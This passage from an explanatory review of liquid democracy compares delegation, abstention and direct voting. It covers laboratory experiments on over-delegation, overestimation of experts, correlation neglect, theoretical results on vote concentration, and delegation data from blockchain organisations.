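| Most likely share of disputed decisions that delegation or abstention got right | 46% | 47–48% | 52–53% | 57% |

The 70% in the middle row is the share of replications in which voting by all did better than delegation, not the share of disputed decisions it got right. The paper's introduction confuses the two, saying that voting by all is correct more than two thirds of the time when it and delegation disagree. In groups of five, the most likely result was that delegation was right in about 46% of disputed decisions and voting by all in about 54%. That small disadvantage on each decision is enough for delegation to do worse in most replications. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 46% of the time will show fewer heads than tails in about 70% of series of 60 tosses.

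Only about a quarter of the decisions in groups of five were in dispute, so a gap of eight percentage points in those decisions lowers the group's overall accuracy by about two points. By the same calculation, delegation lowers accuracy by about one point in groups of fifteen. Abstention raises accuracy by about one point in groups of five and two in groups of fifteen.

Running more bootstrap replications does not add evidence, because they all reuse the same participants. If delegation and voting by all were equally good, a sample that favoured voting by all in 70% of replications would still be quite common. For groups of five, that share also differed between the designs, at 85% in Design 1 and 55% in Design 2. So the experiment is strong evidence that people over-delegate, but only weak evidence that their groups would have done better by having everyone vote. It still counts against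 the hope that people will delegate well enough to achieve the gain possible in theory.

### Earlier experiments on abstention

Older work gives some support to the finding that people abstain about as often as they should. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, had 56 Princeton students vote in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had picked by rolling a die. Jar 1 held six white balls and two red ones, and jar 2 held six white and two yellow. Each student saw one ball. Students who saw a red or yellow ball knew which jar it came from, while those who saw a white ball learned nothing about the jar. Students could vote for either jar or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

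Students who saw a coloured ball voted for the correct jar all 422 times. Those who saw a white ball should have abstained whenever the jars were equally likely, and did so 91% of the time.

Abstaining improves the group's accuracy far more here than in the experiment with the boxes. If everyone with a white ball abstains, the group is right 93% of the time, because it can go wrong only when nobody has seen a coloured ball. If they all guess instead, it is right 76% of the time. In Mooers and colleagues' games, the best equilibrium with abstention is less than two percentage points more accurate than having everyone vote. It is also easier to see that a white ball gives no information than to decide what to do with a message that is right 57% of the time.

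The students did less well when jar 1 had a 5 in 9 chance of being the right one. In theory, those with white balls should still have abstained, but only 73% did, while 20% voted for jar 1, which would be the sensible choice for someone deciding alone. Much of the difference came from one of the two sessions, where 30% voted for jar 1, and these votes became less common in later rounds.

In other rounds, a computer cast two or four votes for jar 1, regardless of which jar was the true one. This gave students with white balls a reason to vote for jar 2, because their votes could cancel the computer's and leave the decision to the students who knew the answer. The table compares their choices with the equilibrium.

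| Computer's votes for jar 1 | Chance that jar 1 is right | Abstained (predicted) | Abstained (observed) | Voted for jar 2 (predicted) | Voted for jar 2 (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 64% | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 24% | 19% | 76% | 77% |
| 0 | 5/9 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | 5/9 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 5/9 | 27% | 38% | 73% | 58% |

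In the bottom row, most students with white balls voted for jar 2, even though it was less likely to be right. This is hard to explain unless they were thinking about how their votes would combine with everyone else's. Battaglini and colleagues compare this with a rival theory that people simply vote when they feel confident, which predicts no votes for jar 2. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), a follow-up with groups three times as large, found much the same behaviour.

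But people can also abstain too much. In Morton and Tyran's experiments with unequally informed committees, when the gap in information was large, the best plan was for the less informed to abstain, and most groups settled on it. When the gap was smaller, the committee would have done best if everyone had voted, yet many of the less informed still abstained. They did so about half the time, according to *Corruption in Committees*, a later paper by the same two economists. As in over-delegation, they mistakenly deferred to someone better informed when the group needed their evidence too.

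This result raises doubt about how well people abstained in the experiment with the boxes. The best abstention rate there happened to be 40%, so people inclined to abstain about half the time regardless of the circumstances would have looked nearly optimal. That inclination can't fully explain the result, because participants abstained mostly when their own accuracy was low and seldom when it was 0.65 or more. Still, they might have abstained too often in a game where everyone ought to vote. Mooers and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mengel and Rivas (2017) in which people abstained too little, though the task was more complicated and much of the behaviour looked random.

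People also defer less when they have a reason to distrust the experts. Morton and Tyran (2015) told committee members that the experts might be corrupt, and non-experts became significantly less likely to abstain. When the probability of corruption was low, this helped the committees make better use of their information, because the votes reflected more of the non-experts' own evidence.

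## What changes when nobody knows how accurate the experts are?

In the experiment with the boxes, participants knew exactly how often their own message and the experts' messages were right. Mooers and colleagues suspected that these figures had influenced the results. People who see two percentages may compare themselves with the expert and forget the rest of the group. Someone whose message is right 52% of the time may also think they should go against it about half the time. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that didn't state the accuracies, so participants had to judge for themselves how accurate they and the experts were.

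### The moving dots

The 550 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, watched 300 white dots on a black screen for one second. A few of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Each participant then said which way the group had moved. Vision researchers have long used this task, and it is hard. Only 15 dots (5%) moved together in the easier version, and nine (3%) in the harder one.

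Participants first worked through 120 practice displays, which gradually became harder, and then learned what share they had got right in each block of 20. In the second half they saw another 120. After each display they gave their own answer and then chose whether to vote or delegate or, under the other rule, to vote or abstain. They earned money for their own right answers and for their group's.

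The experts were the top-scoring fifth of each group over the preceding 40 displays, so groups of five had one expert, groups of 15 had three, and a group of 125 had 25. Participants knew how the experts qualified and how many there were, but not how well they had scored. Experts always had to vote. Because people took part at different times, the researchers put them into groups afterwards, so nobody could find out during the experiment how their group was doing.

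| | Groups of 5 and 15 (easier) | Groups of 125 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' accuracy | 63% | 59% |
| Other members' accuracy | 58% | 55.5% |

The experts were only slightly better than the others. In the experiment with the boxes, the gap averaged 10 percentage points. Some participants also did worse than random guessing, which neither Condorcet's theorem nor the first experiment allows for. In the easier version, 9% of participants got fewer than half of the 120 displays right. If everyone had had a 59% chance of getting each display right, matching the overall average, only about 2% would have scored that low.

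### Who gave up their vote

Delegation was again much more common than abstention, more than twice as common in groups of five and 60% more common in groups of fifteen. The study's regressions imply that participants in these groups delegated about half the time and abstained a little over a quarter of the time. So the stated percentages can't have been the main reason people delegated so often in the first experiment.

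People mostly delegated or abstained in the box experiment when their message was weak. In the second experiment, with the dots, a participant's actual accuracy was at best a very weak predictor of whether they voted. Many people who delegated were about as good at the task as those who kept their votes, and many poor performers still voted.

### How the groups did

Large groups did far better than small ones under every rule. Groups of five were right about 65% of the time, while groups of 125 were right 90 to 95% of the time, even though their members saw harder displays and were individually right only 56% of the time.

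Because everyone gave their own answer before deciding whether to vote, the researchers knew what each group would have decided if everyone had voted. They compared the rules with the same bootstrap method as before, using only decisions on which two rules disagreed.

| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 | Groups of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real decisions per rule | 1,440 | 720 | 120 |
| Replications in which voting by all beat delegation | 87% | 97% | 95% |
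| Replications in which voting by all beat abstention | 58% | 69% | 48% |

For groups of five, the most likely estimate is that when delegation and voting by all gave different answers, delegation was right 46% of the time and voting by all 54%. The two methods differed on about a quarter of all decisions, so delegation lowered these groups' accuracy by about two percentage points. The evidence is stronger this time mainly because there were many more decisions.

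The figures for the largest groups deserve less weight because each rule had only one group of 125. *Delegation under Liquid Democracy* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides on the same experiments, reports that delegation and voting by all gave different results in about 12% of the large group's decisions, or about 14 out of 120.

In groups of five and fifteen, abstention did slightly worse than having everyone vote, whereas it had done slightly better with the boxes. A likely reason is that abstention helps when the least accurate members stay out. If the abstainers are nearly as accurate as the voters, the group loses their evidence and gains almost nothing.

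### Inflated beliefs about the experts

At the end, participants estimated what percentage of the second-half displays they had got right and what percentage the experts had. They earned 25 cents for an estimate within five percentage points of the true figure.

| | Easier version: believed | Easier version: actual | Harder version: believed | Harder version: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy (average) | 58% | 59% | 55% | 56% |
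| Experts' accuracy (average) | 71% | 63% | 70% | 59% |

On average, people judged their own accuracy almost perfectly but overestimated the experts' accuracy by 8 points in the easier version and 11 in the harder one. They believed the experts were 13 to 15 points more accurate than themselves, when the real difference was 3 to 5 points.

Mooers and colleagues suggest that people overlooked regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good score to be followed by a more ordinary one. In any one block of 20 displays, the best fifth of participants were right 74% of the time in the easier version and 73% in the harder one, and participants' estimates were close to these scores. But people in the top fifth have usually been lucky as well as good, and the luck does not carry over to the next block.

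The effect can be large. Suppose five people are each right exactly 59% of the time. Over 40 displays, the best of them will score about 68% on average, just by luck. If that person becomes the expert, their chance of being right on the next display is still 59%. The real experts kept part of their lead, so they had some extra skill, but much less than their past scores implied.

A company that tries five AI systems on 40 questions and adopts the one that scores best would overestimate it for the same reason, though this is an inference, since the experts in the experiment were people. A longer trial would reduce the error. With 4,000 questions, luck would affect the score about a tenth as much. But a longer trial would not correct the separate overestimate that arises if the questions at work are harder than those in the trial.

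These beliefs predicted behaviour much better than actual accuracy did. In Campbell and colleagues' analysis of all 550 participants, someone who thought the experts' lead over them was ten points larger gave up their vote about six percentage points more often. Actual accuracy had no statistically significant effect. The evidence on beliefs is rough, because each person answered only two questions. They answered them at the end, so some may have rated the experts highly because they had been delegating to them. Beliefs don't explain why delegation was more popular than abstention, since delegation was still 23 to 25 percentage points more common among people with the same beliefs.

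### Why over-delegation cannot be measured here

Mooers and colleagues do not say that participants over-delegated in this experiment. That would require knowing the best rate of delegation, which depends on how accurate each member believes they, the experts and everyone else are. The two questions at the end give too little information about those beliefs.

A rough calculation shows how much the best rate depends on beliefs. It uses a group of five in the easier version and assumes that the four ordinary members are each right 58% of the time, that everyone's mistakes are independent, and that nobody knows which of the four is best. The group's chance of being right is then as follows.

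| Number who delegate | If the expert is right 71% of the time (believed) | If the expert is right 63% of the time (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.694 | 0.665 |
| One | 0.714 | 0.656 |
| Two or more | 0.710 | 0.630 |

At the expert's actual accuracy, nobody should delegate, because the expert's signal is worth only about 1.65 ordinary signals. As in the earlier examples with one expert, the first delegation helps only if the expert's signal is worth at least two, which here would require an accuracy of about 66%.

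If the expert is as accurate as the members believe, its signal is worth about 2.8 ordinary ones, so exactly one member should delegate. But the four members can't agree on who that should be. If they must all follow the same plan, the best one is for each to delegate with a probability of 63%. The probability is this high because, under these beliefs, having too many members delegate barely lowers the group's accuracy (from 0.714 to 0.710), while having none delegate lowers it by two percentage points.

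Delegating half the time is therefore slightly too little if the believed figure is right, but far too much given the actual one. If all four members delegated half the time, they would expect the group to be right 71% of the time, compared with 69% if everyone voted. In fact, the group would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 66.5% if everyone voted. This loss of about 2.5 percentage points is close to the experiment's result for groups of five, where delegation reduced accuracy by roughly two points.

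The calculation shows that people who reason well about delegation could still delegate far too much if they overestimated the expert. It doesn't show that individual participants chose sensibly, because it assigns all of them the average belief. Overestimation can't explain excessive delegation in the first experiment, where participants knew the experts' accuracy.

### What a wrong estimate costs

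The harm from overestimating an expert depends on how many votes the expert holds. The five-member group used earlier to explain the theory had an expert with an accuracy of 0.70, two members with 0.68 and two weak members with 0.52. Suppose the members still believe the expert's accuracy is 0.70, but it is really 0.60.

| What the two weak members do | Group accuracy, expert at 0.70 | Group accuracy, expert at 0.60 | How often the expert decides the result |
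|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote | 0.720 | 0.684 | 35% |
| One delegates, one votes | 0.738 | 0.667 | 71% |
| Both delegate | 0.700 | 0.600 | 100% |
| Both abstain | 0.767 | 0.724 | 44% |

The group does better with one delegation than with everyone voting if the expert is as good as the members think, but worse if the expert's accuracy is 0.60. The break-even accuracy is about 0.65, so overestimating the expert by a little over five percentage points is enough to make the delegation harmful. Participants in the dot experiment overestimated the experts by more than that. Having both weak members abstain remains the best of the four arrangements, because the two members with an accuracy of 0.68 can still outvote the expert.

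The last column explains the differences. Let p be the expert's accuracy, R the group's chance of being right when the expert is right, and W its chance of being right when the expert is wrong. Then

group accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W = W + p × (R − W).

As long as the members' behaviour stays the same and their mistakes are independent of the expert's, R and W do not depend on p, so a graph of the group's accuracy against the expert's is a straight line with slope R − W. This slope is also the probability that the expert decides the result, which happens when the other votes are close enough that whichever side the expert takes wins. If everyone votes, R is 0.825 and W is 0.474, so the slope is 0.35, and each percentage point drop in the expert's accuracy lowers the group's accuracy by about a third of a point. With one delegation, the group's accuracy drops by 0.71 points, and with two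 it drops by a full point.

A steep line also means larger gains when the expert is better than expected. If the expert's accuracy were 0.80, one delegation would raise the group's accuracy from 0.755 to 0.809. Delegation would be a reasonable gamble if people were as likely to underestimate experts as to overestimate them, but in the dot experiment people clearly overestimated them on average.

The straight line also means that only the expert's expected accuracy matters in a single decision, whether a group or one person is deciding. Suppose the expert's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.80, and nobody knows which. With one delegation, the group is right with probability 0.667 in the first case and 0.809 in the second. The average is 0.738, the same as with an expert whose accuracy is known to be 0.70. The members lose accuracy only if their estimate of the average is wrong. Learning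 the expert's actual accuracy would still be useful, because they could stop delegating if it were 0.60, and they might learn it from the expert's record over many decisions.

Even experts whose accuracy everyone knows can have an unlucky run, as happened in the experiment with the boxes. In the first design, experts in the groups of five that could delegate were right only 66.7% of the time, instead of the expected 70%, while the other members were right 62.2% of the time, instead of about 60%. Participants typically delegated when their accuracy was below about 0.60. Mooers and colleagues calculate that, with this threshold, the groups should have done about as well as they would have with everyone voting. They attribute the shortfall to the experts' bad luck combined with frequent delegation.

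## Why do people delegate more readily than they abstain?

In both experiments people delegated more often than they abstained, although in the experiment with the boxes they should have done the opposite. A good explanation therefore has to cover both why people delegate too much and why they do not abstain too much in the same circumstances. Mooers and colleagues discuss four explanations, arguing against the first two and offering the other two as conjectures.

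### Abstaining may feel like shirking

Abstaining may seem cowardly because it means taking no position, whereas people who delegate have at least chosen someone better informed to act for them. If people feel this way, they will abstain less than they otherwise would.

But guilt about abstaining would lead people to abstain too little, and participants in the box experiment abstained about as often as they should have. Such guilt also gives them no reason to delegate too much. Mooers and colleagues add that the moral case against abstaining is weak in these games. Voting was free, so abstaining gave participants no private advantage, and a vote based on a poor signal could hurt everyone. Most uninformed students in the Princeton experiment with the coloured balls abstained when they should have, so any reluctance to abstain was easy to overcome there.

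Guilt could still explain part of the gap. If people are generally too willing to leave decisions to others, and guilt holds them back only from abstaining, abstention could end up near the best rate by accident. But many of the less informed members of Morton and Tyran's committees abstained when they should have voted, which counts against this explanation.

### Distrust of the other voters

People may also worry that too many badly informed members are voting, which would give them a reason to delegate but not to abstain. For example, a group of five might have an expert who is right 70% of the time and a member who expects the other three non-experts to vote.

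By the earlier calculation, when this member's choice matters, the expert's side is right 61% of the time if the other non-experts are 60% accurate, and 68% of the time if they are only 52% accurate. So someone who is 65% accurate and believes the others are only 52% accurate should delegate if they can, but should never abstain, because a coin toss would then decide the tied vote.

This matches the behaviour of well-informed participants quite well. But participants in the box experiment usually learned after each round how many others had delegated or abstained. Anyone who delegated because too many people were voting should have delegated less after seeing that many others had delegated.

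Mooers and colleagues found very little sign of this. For each additional person who had delegated in the previous round, participants were 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points less likely to delegate, depending on the design and group size, but none of these four estimates was statistically significant. Only one of the four corresponding estimates for abstention was even marginally significant. In groups of five in Design 2, each additional abstainer raised the probability of abstaining by 3.6 percentage points.

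This test is limited because the feedback didn't reveal how accurate the remaining voters were. The computer also drew new accuracies every round, so one round's count was a poor guide to the next, and a participant with a settled view of the others might sensibly have ignored it. Still, people continued to delegate too much in the last ten rounds, after many rounds of seeing that a large share of the others had delegated. Participants in the dot experiment had no feedback about other people's choices, so distrust could have played a larger role there.

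### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence that share a source as if they were separate. Someone who makes this mistake about delegation may count an expert's three votes as three opinions, although all three rest on one signal.

The table shows how attractive delegation would then look in a group with one expert who is right 70% of the time and four other members who are each right 60% of the time.

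| Number who delegate | Group accuracy expected by someone who counts each delegated vote as a new expert signal | Actual group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| One | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Two | 0.781 | 0.700 |
| Three | 0.810 | 0.700 |
| Four | 0.837 | 0.700 |

Only the first delegation helps, but each later one seems to help too. Abstention can't create this illusion, because each remaining vote still comes from a different person's signal.

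*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) provides the best evidence that people make such mistakes. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

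In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and could do the same for C and D. If they averaged the four numbers they saw, they would get 9.88, because A's estimate would count too heavily. The median answer was 9.1 in this group and 8 in the group that saw the separate estimates.

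Both groups had the same information, and before starting, participants had to answer questions that tested whether they understood how the averages worked. Even so, the groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Participants who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned on top of their fixed payment.

Enke and Zimmermann score the mistake from 0, for someone who separates the estimates correctly, to 1, for someone who takes the averages at face value. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate estimates. Tripling the payments for accuracy made people spend longer on the tasks but left the mistake almost unchanged. Most people scored close to 0 or 1, so the median doesn't show the split between those who noticed the problem and those who missed it.

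Three further versions suggest that participants struggled to notice the overlap rather than to do the arithmetic. With only two computers and one average, the mistake disappeared. It returned when participants received the same two estimates in four overlapping messages, although the calculation was no harder. When people alternated between separate and overlapping estimates, and so had to pay attention to the difference, the average score fell from 0.54 to about 0.29.

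Experience may not teach people to avoid the mistake. In the task above, the true number was 10, so people who gave A's estimate too much weight came closer to it. In a related trading experiment, participants saw the true value and their own profits after every round but learned little.

Later studies found similar results. Hossain and Okui (2024), in *Belief formation under signal correlation*, found that people neglected correlation, and their models describe people who give strongly correlated signals too much weight. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, gave people possibly redundant information about their performance on an IQ test. Participants underestimated how much identical messages raised the likelihood of a single source, especially when the news was flattering.

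None of these experiments involved delegating votes, so applying their results to delegation is an inference. An expert's extra votes are exact copies, which might be easier to recognise than overlapping averages, but members have to decide whether to delegate before they know how many copies there will be.

### Groups facing misleading agreement

A group might catch a mistake that one person misses. In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) tested how individuals and groups handle evidence in which agreement can be a warning sign.

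Fehrler and colleagues registered the design in 2020. A computer picks a red or a blue urn with equal probability, and participants try to work out which. Each urn has three balls of its own colour and two of the other, and participants get three draws, with each ball returned before the next. In the misleading version, one of the urns, say the red one, has a 50% chance of producing three blue balls regardless of its contents.

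Three blue balls are therefore more likely to come from the red urn. The blue urn produces them with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the red urn with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.532. The probability that the urn is red is then 0.532/(0.532 + 0.216) = 0.71. Someone who treats the draws as independent will choose blue and be right 29% of the time.

The best rule is to choose red after zero or three blue balls, and blue after one or two. Someone who follows it is right 68% of the time overall, compared with 49% for someone who always chooses the majority colour, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

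In an experiment reported by Fehrler and colleagues, some participants saw all three balls and decided alone. Others were in groups of three, where each member saw one ball, could tell the others its colour, and then voted. Participants did poorly overall, and groups were about as accurate as individuals. Sharing information and voting therefore gave little protection against misleading agreement.

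This is consistent with correlation neglect, but correlation neglect may not be the only cause. Participants also had to realise that one blue ball and two red ones were evidence for the blue urn, which is hard to see even for someone who knows that the draws can be linked. It is easier to recognise that three votes from one expert are a single opinion.

### Forgetting the other voters

The remaining explanation, which Mooers and colleagues call equilibrium neglect, is that people compare only themselves with the expert. Someone who forgets the rest of the group will delegate whenever the expert is more accurate than they are, which would be right if only the two of them were involved. Abstaining, by contrast, reminds people of the other members because they wonder who will vote instead.

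Mooers and colleagues found that non-experts with at least 65% accuracy, who should all have voted, delegated much more often than they abstained (37% against 9% in groups of five). Adjusting for accuracy, the round, and the order of the games hardly changed the difference.

Forgetting the other voters would also explain why participants hardly reacted to how many others had delegated. But correlation neglect fits the evidence just as well. A member who is right 65% of the time will also want to delegate, whatever the others do, if they mistake a delegated vote for a new signal that is right 70% of the time.

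Either mistake, made fully, would lead every member who is less accurate than the expert to delegate. But participants' probability of delegating fell by roughly 45 to 85 percentage points as their accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, depending on the design and group size. So either only some people make these mistakes, as in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, or people make them only in part.

The equilibrium neglect explanation also assumes that abstention reminds people of the other voters. Someone who thought only about the expert would abstain as readily as delegate, since either choice would seem to leave the decision to the expert. Participants' choices are consistent with this assumption but do not show that it is true.

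### How to tell the two mistakes apart

Mooers and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one person would distribute votes among several computer experts of known accuracy, each of which always votes according to its own signal. In another version, the person would instead choose which computers vote and which abstain.

For example, suppose the person has five votes to divide among five computers with accuracies of 0.70, 0.68, 0.68, 0.52 and 0.52. If the person splits the votes two, two and one among the three best computers, any two of them form a majority, and the result is right 76.7% of the time. If the person gives three or more votes to the best computer, its answer always wins, and the result is right only 70% of the time.

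Participants in this task decide alone, so forgetting other people's decisions cannot explain any over-delegation. If they still gave the best computer too many votes when dividing votes among the computers, but let several computers vote when they could only choose which ones took part, that would support correlation neglect. If they spread votes well in both versions, over-delegation in groups would more likely come from forgetting the other voters.

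## When does delegation match or beat direct voting?

In Mooers and colleagues' experiments, a computer or a test score picked the experts, and participants were strangers. Supporters of liquid democracy instead expect people to choose delegates they know, reasoning that someone who can't judge a question may still know who can. Delegation is also usually transitive, so if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, C casts all three votes. Whether this beats direct voting (the usual name in this literature for voting by all) depends largely on how many votes end up with the same person.

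### Votes piling up on one delegate

The German Pirate Party adopted an online system of this kind in 2010. One member, a linguistics professor, received so many delegations that, as Der Spiegel put it, his "vote was like a decree" (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*).

Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved in 2021 that this can happen even if people delegate only to those who know more than they do. In their model, people belong to a social network, and each person's choice about delegating depends only on their own acquaintances. A rule for making that choice has "positive gain" if it makes the group more accurate in at least some cases, and it does "no harm" if it never makes large groups noticeably less accurate. No rule of this kind can meet both conditions.

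Delegation can do worse than direct voting even when everyone who delegates chooses someone better informed. Suppose 100 people in a star-shaped network are each right 60% of the time, and each knows only a 101st member, who is right 80% of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 100 delegate to the 101st member, the group is right 80% of the time, and adding members doesn't help. None of the 100 can see that the other 99 have chosen the same delegate. A rule that prevented delegation here would also prevent it in other networks where it would help.

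Kahng and his co-authors also show that capping the number of votes one delegate can hold solves the problem, provided the cap grows very slowly with the size of the group. But somebody then has to monitor and control the delegations.

### When the votes spread out

The impossibility result is about worst cases. Procaccia later joined Halpern and others in asking what happens in more typical ones, and Berinsky and colleagues present the resulting theory. In it, anyone can delegate to anyone, and people's choices are partly random, with probabilities that depend on how accurate they and the possible delegates are. Delegation does no harm in large groups if two conditions hold:

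1. The largest number of votes held by any one delegate becomes a negligible share of the total as the group grows.
2. Delegation raises the average accuracy of the votes, counting each delegate once for every vote they hold, by at least some fixed amount.

The first condition keeps enough separate judgements for Condorcet's theorem to apply, and the second ensures that those judgements are better than before delegation.

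Berinsky and colleagues prove that three patterns of behaviour meet both conditions. In the first, everybody is equally likely to delegate, and those who do choose at random among people more accurate than themselves. In the second, less accurate people delegate more often but choose their delegates without regard to accuracy. This works because the people who keep their votes are more accurate than average. In the third, everybody is equally likely to delegate, and those who do tend to choose more accurate people, though not always.

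If members are right more than half the time on average, a large group that votes directly is almost certain to be right, so delegation can at best match it. Delegation can beat direct voting in large groups when the average member is right less than half the time. For example, suppose half the members are right 30% of the time and delegate 80% of the time, while the other half are right 60% of the time and delegate 20% of the time. The average member is right 45% of the time, so a large group that votes directly will almost always be wrong. Those who keep their votes are right 54% of the time on average, so a large enough group that delegates will almost always be right, even if people choose their delegates at random.

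In small groups, delegation can also help when the average member is right more than half the time, but again the votes have to be spread across several delegates. The next table is for a group of fifteen with three experts who are right with probability 0.70, nine ordinary members at 0.60 and three weak members at 0.52, all with independent errors.

| What the three weak members do | Group accuracy |
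|---|---|
| Vote | 0.798 |
| Abstain | 0.807 |
| Delegate to three different experts | 0.832 |
| Delegate, two to one expert and one to another | 0.818 |
| All delegate to the same expert | 0.787 |

The same three delegations can therefore raise the group's accuracy by more than three percentage points or lower it by one. If each weak member picks an expert at random, the group's accuracy averages 0.818, so even without perfect coordination, delegating is better on average than abstaining.

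### Experiments among people who knew one another

Revel, Halpern and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, tested delegation on 101 people in six existing groups in Morocco, the United States, France and the Netherlands. Participants answered 25 true-or-false questions across five tasks. The tasks covered which country a landmark was in, which film a piece of music came from, what an English idiom meant, how upcoming sports events would turn out, and which cup hid a ball at the end of a magic trick.

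Before each task, participants read a short description of it and chose whether to answer the questions themselves or delegate the whole task to a named member of their group. At the end, they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers knew how everyone would have voted. Participants earned nothing for correct answers.

Participants delegated 28% of the time. Compared with those who delegated, participants who voted directly were right about 8 percentage points more often, and those who received delegated votes were right about 6 points more often. The differences were largest for the idioms, at 19 and 17 points. For the film music, neither difference was distinguishable from zero, so people apparently didn't know which of their friends were good at it.

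Delegation slightly improved the score of all six groups.

| Group | Members | Right votes if everyone votes | Right votes with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 11 | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Mixed university class | 12 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Graduate class | 32 | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Sports team | 14 | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| Financial association | 17 | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Employees, students and faculty | 15 | 67.8% | 70.3% |

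Revel and colleagues say the samples were too small for any of these gains to be statistically significant. The groups also answered mostly the same questions, so six results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look.

Another problem is that the table gives the share of votes that were right, not how often the majority was right, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the five-member group used earlier to explain the theory, the average vote is right 62% of the time if everyone votes and 69% of the time if both weak members delegate to the expert. Yet the group's accuracy falls from 0.720 to 0.700, because the expert then decides alone. The gains in the table are therefore evidence that votes moved to more accurate people, which is the second of the two conditions, but not that the groups made better decisions.

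Berinsky and colleagues report a larger set of six experiments with the same basic design. The 168 participants, in groups of 14 to 50, faced eight questions per task and cast over 11,000 votes. This time they delegated 47% of the time, though the rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the task. More accurate people delegated less. According to the fitted curve, someone who was right 43% of the time would delegate about 60% of the time, and someone who was right 88% of the time would delegate about 36%. More accurate people also tended to receive more votes, though the relationship was weak.

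Votes seldom became concentrated among a few people. About 5% of those who voted directly received five or more delegations, and controlling half the votes usually took roughly the square root of the number of voters, or about seven people in a group of 49. In one experiment, however, more than half the votes went to a single participant.

Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was more likely overall than direct voting to find the right answer. They mainly analyze how people delegated, and compare accuracy in an appendix. Their strongest evidence for delegation is therefore indirect. People behaved roughly as the theory requires, but the benefits it predicts are for large groups whose members err independently.

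These participants delegated about as often as those in Mooers and colleagues' experiments, where delegation seemed to make groups slightly less accurate, so the better result here isn't due to less delegation. A likelier explanation is that participants here could delegate to any of their colleagues, whereas in Mooers and colleagues' groups of five, every delegated vote went to the single expert.

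### Delegation in blockchain organisations

Outside the laboratory, the best data come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), projects that run largely on blockchain software and whose members have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative*, Hall summarises a study, conducted with Sho Miyazaki, of 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, covering over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals.

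Only about 17% of voting power was delegated, and delegates took part in 33% of votes on average. Many of the delegated tokens went to a few popular delegates. These delegates usually held a small fraction of all tokens but a much larger share of the votes cast, because so many tokens went unused. For example, a delegate with 5% of the tokens casts half the votes if only 10% of tokens take part. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a survey of 21 organisations. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or fewer than ten delegates had over half the voting rights.

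Hall concludes in *Liquid democracy in the wild* that the basic obstacle is low participation, rather than the over-delegation that theorists worry about. This need not contradict the experiments, in which people sometimes delegated half the time or more, because the two rates measure different things.

In the laboratory, everyone had to make a choice in every round, and delegating took one click. Token holders can ignore a proposal, and most do. Delegating takes them some effort, and those with few tokens have little reason to bother. The 17% is also a share of all voting power, including tokens that nobody uses. If the holders of another 17% of tokens voted directly, half of the active voting power would be delegated, much as in the experiments. Because small and medium holders delegate most, the share of holders who delegate may be higher than the share of tokens delegated.

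Experts in the experiments had to vote, but delegation has a different effect when delegates don't turn up. If delegates take part in a third of votes, the people who chose them have in effect abstained from the other two thirds.

None of this shows whether token holders delegate too much or too little in the sense used here, because the data don't record which proposals had a right answer or who knew it. More active delegates attracted more tokens, so people weren't choosing at random, but more active delegates aren't necessarily right more often.

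### Casting only part of one's votes

Strnad argues that there is an easier way to give better-informed people more weight. In what Strnad calls partial abstention, each member gets a large number of votes and casts only some of them, in proportion to the logarithmic weight that their accuracy warrants.

In the five-member group, suppose each member has 500 votes and agrees to cast 100 per unit of weight. The expert casts 85, the two members at 0.68 cast 75 each, and the two weak members cast 8 each. These votes match the ideal weights, so the group reaches its best possible accuracy, 0.767. An allotment of 500 votes is more than enough, since even a member who is right 99% of the time would cast only 460.

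Members need to know only their own accuracy and the agreed rate, whereas to delegate well they have to know how accurate the possible delegates are and how many votes each already holds. Strnad's point holds even if members can split their votes among several delegates, because giving votes to some members and not others always requires a judgement about those members.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes people know exactly how accurate they are. In the experiment with the moving dots, participants judged this well on average, but an individual's actual accuracy barely predicted whether they kept their vote. In the group of five, such mistakes do limited damage. If the two weak members think they are as good as the expert, they will cast 85 votes each, any three members will form a majority, and the group's accuracy will be 0.720, the same as under ordinary voting. Strnad accepts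 that the assumptions are very strong and uses them mainly as a minimum test, since a voting method that does badly even under such helpful conditions is unlikely to be good.

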